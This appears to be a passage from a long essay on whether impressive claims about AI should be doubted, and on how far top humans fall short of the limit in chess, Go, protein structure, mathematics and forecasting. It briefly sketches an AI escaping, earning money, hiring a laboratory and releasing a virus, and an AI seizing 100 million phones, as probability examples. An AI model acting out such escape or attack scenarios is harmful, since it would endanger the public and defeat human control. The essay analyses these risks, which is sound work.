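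The width of the human range affects how quickly AI will pass through it. In Alexander's example of a narrow range, a machine reaches the level of an average person on 1 January and Einstein's on 2 January. If the range is wide and progress is steady, AI systems will be useful but clearly worse than the best people for years, which gives everyone more time to notice problems. AI Impacts cautions that the time AI took to cross the human range in the past would be a worse guide if AI began improving itself.

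Alexander thinks a wide range is also a reason to worry. If evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a short time, and that distance is enormous, then intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. This argument that intelligence has room to grow depends on how quickly evolution crossed the distance as well as on how wide the range is. He admits that the argument didn't match the progress of AI at the time, when each improvement to a chess program took a lot of work.

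Some critics of Yudkowsky's diagram think the best human chess players may be closer to perfect play than to the median player. This is quite possible on the Elo scale. If the median player is rated about 1000, the highest human rating, 2882, is about 1,880 points above the median, so the critics are right if perfect play would rate below about 4,760. But a player rated a few hundred points higher than an opponent wins most games, so a champion could be much closer to perfect play than to the median and still lose nearly every game to a perfect player.

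In general, how much people differ at a skill doesn't tell us how far a machine could surpass the best of them. Adults differ greatly in how well they spell common English words, but the best make no mistakes, so a machine can't beat them. They differ much less in how many random digits they can repeat after hearing them once, usually around seven, yet a phone can repeat a million. AI Impacts says its evidence doesn't address how far above humans intelligence could go. Even if people turn out to differ little in how persuasive they are, a machine might be far more persuasive than all of them or hardly more persuasive at all.

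## Whether an impressive claim is for that reason less plausible

When we can't tell from records or theory how far a machine could surpass us, people often judge a claim about AI by how incredible it sounds. A computer that could outwit every government on Earth sounds like a genie, which most of us have good reasons not to believe in. Part of this doubt is justified, but it is easy to discount the claim twice for the same reason.

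### What is sound in the doubt

A claim that something "can do at least X" can only become less probable as X grows. Any AI that could crack nine safes in ten could also crack one in ten, so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. If Y is the harder feat, then

chance of managing Y = chance of managing X × chance that something able to manage X can also manage Y.

The last factor may be close to 1. A printing press that can make 100 identical copies of a page needs little more than paper and time to make 100,000, although someone who had never seen a press would have found the first number hard to believe and the second even harder. By contrast, a man who lifts 200 kilograms gives us hardly any reason to expect that anyone can lift 600.

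In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for demanding strong evidence. He advised believing a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. By Bayes' rule, if an event has a one-in-a-million chance, and a usually honest witness would report it falsely one time in a thousand, the odds after hearing the report are still about a thousand to one against the event.

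Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe that water turns solid in the cold. Hume thought the prince was right to want strong testimony, but he didn't count frost as a miracle, because the prince had never seen water in a cold climate. We are in a similar position with superhuman AI. Nearly all our experience of minds comes from humans and other animals, and we can infer little from it about minds that no animal could have.

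Suppose someone lists what would have to be true for a vastly superhuman AI to exist, checks each item and arrives at a probability of 5 per cent. They then cut the figure to 0.5 per cent because such a machine would be practically a god. If the 5 per cent already reflects everything they know about how hard the abilities are to achieve, they have no basis for the cut. Discounting a claim further because it sounds astonishing is an impressiveness bias. An ordinary sceptic would go back to the list and look for an item they had judged too generously.

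Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes a broader habit of rejecting whatever doesn't resemble the things we know. The habit usually works, as when we reject the idea that an egg could unscramble itself. It fails when a law we know should override it, for example when we can calculate that a helium balloon will rise. It also fails over long periods, because the world changes. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that radio would soon carry a human voice across the Atlantic.

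Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries, people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out what seemed absurd. A commenter objected that he had picked his examples from things that did happen, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which were about right. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to citing famous failed predictions about chess computers. Sounding absurd is weak evidence against a claim, but it counts for something if we know nothing else about the claim.

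### Size and complexity

A preference for simple explanations doesn't justify an extra discount on impressive claims either, because a huge effect can have a simple cause. A hypothesis's complexity here is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could simulate it, and one common rule halves the hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, notes that 20 bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable (2²⁰), so bringing it back to roughly even odds takes evidence a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than otherwise. Ordinary observation can provide evidence this strong. If you toss a coin 20 times, the exact sequence you get had about a one-in-a-million chance, and you believe it as soon as you see it.

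The rule doesn't penalise size. Slammer, a computer worm that spread in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Moore and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 computers, and the same code could have infected a hundred times as many if that many had been vulnerable.

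The programmer Maciej Cegłowski opens his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words, by recalling that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release a lot of energy, and the same reaction would burn a roomful of air or all the air on Earth. Although the end of the world might sound exaggerated, the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could keep itself going, and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

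We should treat claims about AI in the same way. The hypothesis that a machine can do a thousand impressive things, each by a separate mechanism, is complex. It is much simpler to suppose that one training method, with enough computing power, produces a system that is good at a thousand things. That may be false, but the number of abilities doesn't make it improbable. A hypothesis can still be complex even if it takes few words to state. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning in English, but simulating Thor's mind would take a longer program than simulating the equations of electromagnetism. "A superintelligent machine did it" is just as short and may be just as complex.

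### When size should count

In 2007 Yudkowsky devised a puzzle, Pascal's mugging, in which the size of a claim does seem to affect its plausibility. A stranger tells you that he runs our world as a computer simulation and will save an enormous number of lives if you give him five dollars. If he offers to save a googol lives (1 followed by 100 zeros), the complexity rule can make his story improbable enough to offset that number. The story probably takes more than 332 bits to describe, and 2⁻³³² is about one in a googol.

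So he offers a googolplex instead, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. The stakes are now far higher, but the story is hardly any longer. If you decide by multiplying lives by probability, you now have to pay him, and you also have to base everything else you do on equally far-fetched possibilities.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a further penalty, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of N others, so the chance that any given person is one of them is roughly one in N. Multiplying that chance by N lives makes the offer worth about one life, however large a number the stranger picks.

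Someone who applied this penalty rigidly could never learn that they were wrong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger tears open the sky and the listener still won't believe him, because no evidence that fits into a human brain could outweigh odds of a googolplex to one. The listener could instead multiply the offer's expected value by the strength of the evidence. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when the stranger is honest, the offer is then worth about a billion lives, and the listener pays. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. If he saw a hole in the sky, he would rather question whether his initial probability should have been so tiny, and he calls the problem wide open.

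Claims about AI involve much smaller numbers. The leverage penalty applies to a claim that one particular start-up's program will decide the fate of all eight billion people alive. The prior odds of such a claim are about one in eight billion, and overcoming them takes roughly 33 bits of evidence (2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion). The claim that a particular man is the pope starts at the same odds, and a newspaper photograph is usually enough to settle it. The penalty doesn't apply to the claim that some AI system might one day affect everybody, because that claim doesn't single out any one system.

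Yudkowsky regrets inventing the phrase "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. Cegłowski complains that AI alarmism typically multiplies enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of future people, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

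### What the experiments measured

Children often think improbable events are impossible. Shtulman and Carey, in *Improbable or impossible?* (2007), asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. Children of all ages rejected events adults considered impossible, but also frequently rejected events adults thought merely improbable. Three more experiments, which asked the question in other ways, confirmed this for preschoolers.

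Even younger children seem to know the difference between improbable and impossible events when they see them for themselves. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, Stahl and Feigenson (2024) showed 335 two- and three-year-olds nearly identical events, some improbable and some impossible. Children who saw an impossible event were then much better at learning the name of a new toy than those who saw an improbable one. Shtulman told The Public's Radio that children find the distinction harder without physical evidence. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged four to six either an ordinary or an improbable fact, and found that children were more willing to accept an improbable event if it resembled one they already knew about.

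Adults usually accept that improbable events can happen, so we can't assume these results apply to them. But most adults know powerful AI only from descriptions, the situation that gives children trouble, and have nothing very similar to compare it with.

McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics*, studied how adults rank things they know to be impossible. They asked 201 people to imagine a world with wizards and rank ten spells by the effort each would take. Of the 195 who passed an attention check, 53 per cent ranked conjuring a frog out of nothing as the hardest. Turning a frog purple ranked as the easiest overall, and levitating it one foot also ranked as fairly easy.

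In a second study, 158 people rated the difficulty of these spells and another 182 rated mostly larger versions, such as conjuring a cow or levitating the frog 100 feet. The larger spells got higher ratings, even though nobody saw both versions, and the order of difficulty hardly changed. A third study with 479 people gave nearly the same results. Familiarity with fantasy books, films and games made almost no difference.

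People evidently share a sense of how much effort an impossible act would take, which depends on both the kind of act and its size. McCoy and Ullman conjecture that this extends to spells on the mind, so that making somebody support a hated sports team would seem harder than changing their taste in jam. People may judge the reported powers of an AI in a similar way. But the participants were rating effort in an imaginary world, and real difficulty can depend on facts that people don't intuitively consider. For example, physicists levitated a live frog in 1997, using a powerful magnet and the weak magnetism of the water in its body.

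None of these experiments tested beliefs about AI. The magazine GOOD claims that our sense of the absurd evolved on the plains of Africa and misfires in discussions of AI's future, which is plausible but needs its own test. Researchers could give two groups the same technical evidence about a proposed system and describe its powers more grandly to one of them. If that group thought the system less likely to be possible, the grander description would be the cause.

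Expert forecasts bear more directly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An impressiveness bias could cause this, but the experts may instead have extended an older, slower trend or not kept up with the latest models. One better model can also raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so a dozen low forecasts may reflect a single mistake. To show that the bias was responsible, we would need to know that the experts lowered their forecasts because the results sounded too impressive.

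### Whether superintelligence is a religion

Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He says the imagined AI is all-powerful, all-knowing and either benevolent or the Devil, and that its prophets want urgent action and money. He counts four ways in which it offers immortality, from medical nanotechnology to restoring the dead from a simulation's backups. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the comparison ten years later. A University of Nottingham blog traces an older, spiritual sense of "superintelligence", meaning paranormal insight, to 1839, several decades before the modern meaning took hold.

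Cegłowski explains why the resemblance matters by imagining visitors who present an irrefutable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. You could take what he calls the inside view and weigh their arguments, or take the outside view and conclude from their robes, their remote compound and the way they speak in unison that they are a cult.

This is a good reason to give less weight to how many people believe in superintelligence and how strongly. If a belief satisfies religious needs, people may hold it whether or not it is true. Cegłowski also describes himself as very easy to persuade, and someone who is easy to persuade is right to want a test rather than another clever argument.

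The resemblance to religion is a reason to distrust believers in superintelligence, but it is evidence against their belief only if false beliefs are more likely than true ones to have it. Calls for urgent action and money are weak evidence, because people make them about real epidemics too. The promise of immortality is more suspicious, because many people would wish for it. But this mainly casts doubt on the hopeful predictions. A wish to live forever doesn't explain why someone would expect a machine to kill them, although religions have apocalypses too.

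One of Cegłowski's own examples shows how the outside view can fail. He imagines telling a seventeenth-century alchemist that we have learned to turn base metals into gold, that the gold gives off deadly invisible rays, and that we use the same art to make a metal so powerful that two handfuls can blow up a city. He says this would be hard to explain without sounding mystical, though it is all true. An alchemist who judged these claims by their resemblance to magic would have wrongly rejected nuclear physics.

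Like Alexander, Cegłowski sees no reason to put the limit of intelligence at the human level. He says where that limit lies is an empirical question that we don't know how to answer. The comparison with religion can't settle it either.

He has better arguments that don't depend on the comparison. He points out that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian troops with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus in the 1930s. Like Patel's objection that intelligence isn't power, these cases concern mechanisms that people can investigate. In 2016 he could also say that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", but researchers can now measure many of the abilities involved, such as how well AI systems persuade people or break into computers.

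In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport also asks for a mechanism. He writes that he will worry about fences for a Tyrannosaurus once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. That is the right kind of question, but his evidence that we are nowhere near superintelligence is out of date. He says the best coding models struggle to get beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true of the leading models of 2026.

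### Awe and vivid stories

People can also make the opposite mistake and find a powerful AI more believable because it is impressive. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008) criticises the habit of talking about Einstein as if he had magical gifts. Einstein built on a long debate among physicists, chose an important problem and kept at it for years. Yudkowsky thinks that with a few wrong turns, Einstein would have been just another brilliant man who did nothing very important. One commenter replied that Einstein may have avoided the wrong turns because he was intelligent. Another pointed out how much help he had, including from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who provided a critical piece of the geometry he needed.

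The same awe can distort our view of AI, though the essay isn't about AI. Anyone who thinks of genius as a magic substance, an impression that selective stories about geniuses encourage, may expect a machine with a thousand times as much of it to be able to do anything, without asking where it would get its data and equipment, or who would help it as Grossmann helped Einstein. Studying how Einstein worked corrects this. It also makes it easier to believe that a machine could do similar work, because a machine might be able to follow steps that people can understand.

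A related mistake is to judge an outcome more probable because the story told about it is vivid. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) describes a test given to 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first. In the paper's best-known problem, 85 per cent of 142 students thought that Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank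 teller.

A story in which an AI escapes, earns money, hires a laboratory, orders a virus and releases it has five steps. If each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵), though it may feel likelier than the bare statement that an AI will cause a disaster. A detail can still be a good reason to think disaster more likely if it reveals a route we hadn't thought of. *Pascal's Muggle* compares this to a mathematical claim that seems to have no better than even odds of being true until somebody shows us the step that leads to it. But even if the story makes us raise our estimate, the bare statement is still at least as probable as the story.

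Stories can also make a claim feel less likely. Cegłowski describes a robot comedian that spends a weekend improving itself, and by Monday its jokes are so funny that the human race dies laughing. He admits this is a caricature and says he wants to vaccinate his audience against the argument. The story makes runaway self-improvement feel ridiculous without showing which step would fail.

### How to judge such a claim

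We can't entirely do without a sense of the absurd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander discusses a Saudi plan for a gigantic skyscraper. Even someone who carefully calculates that it would cost ten times its budget has to assume that the Saudis have no secret way to build ten times more cheaply, and sooner or later we have to dismiss such possibilities and stop. He suggests checking our calibration against a record of predictions to see whether we stop too soon.

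A short procedure makes it easier to see where the doubt comes from:

1. State what the AI could do as a minimum amount, and leave out words like "godlike".
2. List what would have to be true for it to do that.
3. Judge each item by the nearest known cases, and take something off for size only where size creates a new obstacle.
4. Decide what evidence would raise or lower the estimate.

One impressive claim is that an AI could seize control of at least 100 million phones in a day. To do this, it would need a flaw that let it in without the owner doing anything, a way to reach the phones, and enough time before the manufacturer sent out a fix. Human hackers have found such flaws, so finding one doesn't require superhuman skill. Many phones run much the same software, so a flaw that opens one may open millions, which makes the number of phones less incredible than it sounds.

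Size creates some obstacles. Not all phones run the same software version, an attack this large would be hard to overlook, and the traffic might clog the network, as Slammer's did. Someone who thinks an attack has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a million phones might reasonably give it a 4 per cent chance of reaching 100 million, provided they can name the obstacles that account for the difference. Both estimates should fall if manufacturers showed that they could block such an attack within an hour, and rise if an AI found several such flaws in fully updated phones during a test.

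## How far the best humans fell short in games, mathematics and protein structure

The simplest way to find out how close the best humans were to the limit of a task is to wait until a machine overtakes them and see how much further it gets. Machines have already overtaken the best humans in chess, Go and protein structure, and have partly done so in mathematics. Scoring in all four is clear enough to measure at least some of the gap.

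### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet a group of AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov was also confident. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, he had beaten 32 chess computers simultaneously in 1985, and he turned down IBM's offer to split the prize money 60–40. He won the 1996 match 4–2. He went into the 1997 rematch thinking that "machines are stupid" and lost.

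Both men underestimated how good computers would soon be. Their mistake is a reason to doubt that machines will stay below the best humans, but we can't infer how far Kasparov was from perfect play from it, or from the end of human help for chess programs in about 2013. Grandmasters had hardly any useful advice left to give by then, which could be true whether the programs were slightly or vastly better than them.

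A player who loses every game may still be nearly perfect. If a grandmaster avoids a losing mistake on 95 per cent of moves, the chance of making none in 60 moves is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. An opponent who never made one would therefore win almost every game.

### Playing without a knight

A handicap is more informative, because if a program starts without one of its pieces and still wins, its opponent must have made mistakes worth at least that piece. In 2007 a program called Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest after starting a pawn down. The next year it started without a knight against a weaker master and lost all four games.

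In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the current handicap at about 2.4 pawns and concludes that the best human play is at least that far from optimal. We can check this against recent games by Leela Chess Zero, a free program with versions that volunteers have trained to play with pieces missing. In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, estimates that a knight is worth about 3 times as much as the pawn in front of the king's bishop, a rook about 4 times and a queen about 8 times.

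Other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and from three threads on a computer-chess forum: Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*; Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*; and Restrepo (2025), *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

| Program plays without | Human's time | Human | Human's result | Source |
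|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | Joel Benjamin | Won 4½–3½ | Blass |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Fabiano Caruana | Lost 8½–½ | Blass |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Lost 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 9½–4½ | Kaufman |
| Queen, but human gives up a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |
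| Queen | 3 min | Jaan Ehlvest | Lost 3–1 | Restrepo |

Alexander's figure holds up for the best players in slow games. Kaufman thinks an extra knight makes a slow game about even for someone rated 2600. The world's best players are rated roughly 200 points higher, so a fair handicap for them is probably a little less than a knight.

The figure of 2.4 pawns is much too low for fast games. Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost heavily with an extra knight. In three-minute games against players from the world's top 50, the version without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. In a footnote, Alexander mentions the AI model Fable's confident claim that no program could ever win after giving up its queen. Ehlvest's defeat contradicts this for three-minute games, although he was 63 and thought he had moved too quickly. A grandmaster would find slow games with an extra queen far easier.

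How far the best humans fall short in chess depends heavily on the time allowed, and much of the gap in fast games comes from human slowness, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slowness can't explain the whole gap. Benjamin had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while the program took about a second per move, and he barely won even with an extra knight.

The handicap the program can overcome has also grown quickly. In March 2024 David Navara beat an early version of the program, which played without a knight, by six wins to two with two draws. That December a version specially trained for such games beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, by six wins to one with seven draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The result changed because the program had got better at finding grandmasters' mistakes, and a later version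 may find more.

### Perfect play and practical play

Kaufman (2025) explains in the thread about Benjamin's match that these programs can play worse when they search more deeply. A deep search shows that every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the program picks the move that would hold out longest against another computer. With a shallower search, it still plays moves that will probably fool a human. Kaufman's team therefore limited the search to 20,000 positions a move when the program played without a knight, and to only 800 when it played without a queen. They raised the 20,000 limit to 30,000 during Benjamin's match because he had more time to avoid being fooled.

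Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also can't take advantage of an opponent who keeps choosing rock. A player who notices the habit can win more often by choosing paper, but risks being exploited too.

A large handicap therefore shows how much people give away to an opponent that looks for their particular weaknesses. They might give away less to a player who made the theoretically best moves and set no traps. Either way, nobody can lose a winning position without making a mistake. In the Jerusalem games, nobody with an extra rook won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90. The practical handicap may be the better measure of danger, because an AI in conflict with people would face them and not a perfect opponent.

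### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. The weaker player starts with extra stones as a handicap. Before 2016, professionals liked to ask how many extra stones they would need against a god who played perfectly, and a common guess was three or four. This was folklore, since nobody had such an opponent to test it against.

The guess has turned out to be fairly good. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and beat him. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, won one of two games against the South Korean program HanDol with the same handicap. Two games are too few for a precise estimate, and later programs may be able to give more stones. But professionals evidently sensed that they had a lot left to learn before anyone could show them what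 it was.

The best humans fell short partly because they lacked knowledge that people could learn. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind researcher David Silver describes a move from AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Teachers said that a move called a shoulder hit belonged on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and spectators wondered whether its operator had made a mistake. The move worked, and professionals now consider such moves reasonable.

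AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over thousands of years. With more training, it dropped some of them in favour of new ones, which top players now study. The best humans had therefore not reached even the human-specific limit, despite centuries of study by many dedicated people.

Strong Go programs also have serious weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained an attacking program to find them in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo treated as safe. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. In a 2024 follow-up, researchers tested three kinds of defence,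 and newly trained attackers defeated all three. A machine can therefore be far better than the best humans at ordinary play and still be far from perfect. People may be able to beat a system that looks unbeatable if they have enough access to search it for flaws.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In an assessment called CASP, held every two years, research groups try to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of units that a prediction places close to their true positions.

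Unlike chess, predicting a protein's structure has a known right answer, so we can measure how far a prediction is from the limit without waiting for a better predictor. From 2006 to 2016, the best groups in the CASP prediction contest typically scored about 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 on them in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, with a typical score of 92.4 across all the proteins. CASP's organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Laboratory measurements have errors too, so there isn't much room for improvement above that score.

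*AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises this as humans levelling off at about 40 per cent accuracy and AlphaFold reaching about 90. But the earlier scores came from teams of specialists using computers and their own prediction software, not from unaided humans. They were much like the trained teams with simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor use as their human benchmark in forecasting. These specialist teams made little progress on the hardest proteins for ten years, and someone watching in 2016 could easily have made the serious mistake of concluding that the remaining error was irreducible.

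### Solved and unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematical ability has to be measured in two ways, because matching experts on problems they have solved is different from solving problems they have been unable to solve. For the first kind, the research institute Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest make up Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent on it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

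The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors don't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent, far more than 5 per cent.

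The problems come from many specialised fields, and probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them. In that sense Astra is above the human range on this test. But a perfect score only requires finding answers the problem writers already had, so the test can't show whether a system is slightly better than those writers combined or a thousand times better.

Unsolved problems have no such cap. Epoch gave AI a fixed budget to work on 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the AI solved two, or about 3 per cent. This score isn't comparable with 97.6 per cent, because unsolved problems are the ones left over after people have solved the others, and mathematicians had solved none of these 68. We also can't assume that the two solutions took more than human ability, because many mathematicians have worked on some Erdős problems and hardly anyone on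 others. A fair comparison would give human experts the same 68 problems and a similar budget.

Some of the most striking claims are still unverified. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. The results without Lean proofs are unverified, and OpenAI says they could contain errors. The release includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Both results, and the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids,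 deserve caution until outside mathematicians have checked them.

If most of these results hold up, they will show that AI can do a lot of new mathematics, but not directly how deep that mathematics is, because an AI with ordinary professional ability could produce 722 modest results by working quickly. One proof that experts had sought for decades would be better evidence of room above the best human mathematicians than hundreds of proofs that nobody had tried to find.

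### Whether these tasks mislead

Someone who thinks the best humans are near the limit in persuasion or politics can accept all of this and answer that chess and mathematics are exact, easy to practise and unlike dealing with people. Readers of Alexander's draft raised part of this objection when he used chess as one of several guides to how good forecasting could get. They pointed out that chess is almost ideal for AI because a program can play millions of games against itself. He agreed, but replied that this affects how practical it is to build a superhuman machine, not how far people are from optimal play.

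He is right to separate the headroom in chess from the cheap practice that helped to reveal it but did not create it. If every practice game had cost a million dollars, nobody would have trained a program strong enough to give a grandmaster a knight's head start. Grandmasters would still have been making the same mistakes without our knowing.

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, often spending months or years on a single one. Other people had already produced this data, just as they have already recorded the conversations that Sotala thinks an AI could learn from.

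The objection is stronger when it concerns which tasks we have measured. In games, we usually discover how much room there is to improve on the best humans only after a machine has done so, so our examples come mostly from tasks where machines could surpass people. Tasks where people are already near the limit don't produce dramatic victories for machines and get little attention. Checkers is a partial exception. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years of competition. In 2007, the programmers of Chinook, the program that had challenged him, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Tinsley must have been close to the limit in practice, even though checkers is exact, easy to practise and too complicated for anyone to calculate fully. Since the best humans can be nearly perfect at checkers but weaker than machines by the equivalent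 of a knight at chess, we can't assume that a new task leaves much room for improvement.

In chess both players can see everything and luck plays no part, so every loss comes from a mistake. Elections and conversations involve hidden information and chance, which may leave less room for skill but don't eliminate it. Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus, a program that beat champion poker players in 2017 even though neither side could see the other's cards. It made unusually large bets that weren't part of top-level play at the time. Unlike elections and conversations, poker has fixed rules and a clear score, and a program can practise it millions of times. But Libratus's win shows that the best humans can fall short of the limit of skill even when chance plays a part.

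The games with missing pieces are slightly more like the social world than ordinary chess, because the program wins by exploiting human mistakes. People learned to deal with this. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and later said that his many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped him. Other players found they could often draw by repeating moves, because the program would usually accept a draw while it was still far behind. Someone a chatbot is trying to manipulate has an even easier way out, since they can end the conversation or ask a friend for advice. Chess players can't do either during a game, so their results may exaggerate what an equally skilful machine could do to people who can walk away.

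## Whether forecasting world events leaves room above the best humans

Researchers now have good comparisons between AI and the best human forecasters, but it is much harder to find out how far either is from the limit of possible accuracy. A chess player can find their mistakes by reviewing the game with a stronger program, but a forecaster who gave a government a 70 per cent chance of surviving the year has nothing similar to check that number against. The government survives or falls, and either result is compatible with 70 per cent.

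### What a forecasting score contains

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the score will on average be

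(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecaster can eliminate the first term by giving the right probability. The second term remains however good the forecaster is, so the average of p(1 − p) over all questions is the irreducible part of the score.

Suppose that, given all public information, each of a large set of events has a 0.9 chance of happening. The floor is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and someone who says 0.8 every time scores 0.10, which looks nearly perfect. But someone with better information might be able to sort the same events into two groups, five-sixths of them with a 0.98 chance and one-sixth with a 0.5 chance. Nine in ten still happen overall, but the floor falls to

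5/6 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.058.

The first forecaster's avoidable error has risen from 0.01 to about 0.042 only because the information is different; the events and forecasts are the same. Even "public information" is a vague standard, since it includes far more documents than any human team has time to read.

Nobody can observe p for an election that happens once, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 can't tell whether 0.01 or 0.042 of that was avoidable. Researchers therefore mostly have to compare forecasters with one another.

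### Level with the superforecasters of 2024

Before 2026, several papers claimed that AI matched superforecasters, but most tested it on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that an AI tested this way may have learned the outcome in training or found it while searching the web. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a continuing test, ForecastBench, that avoids this problem by using events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half its questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

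In July 2026, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. FRI considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

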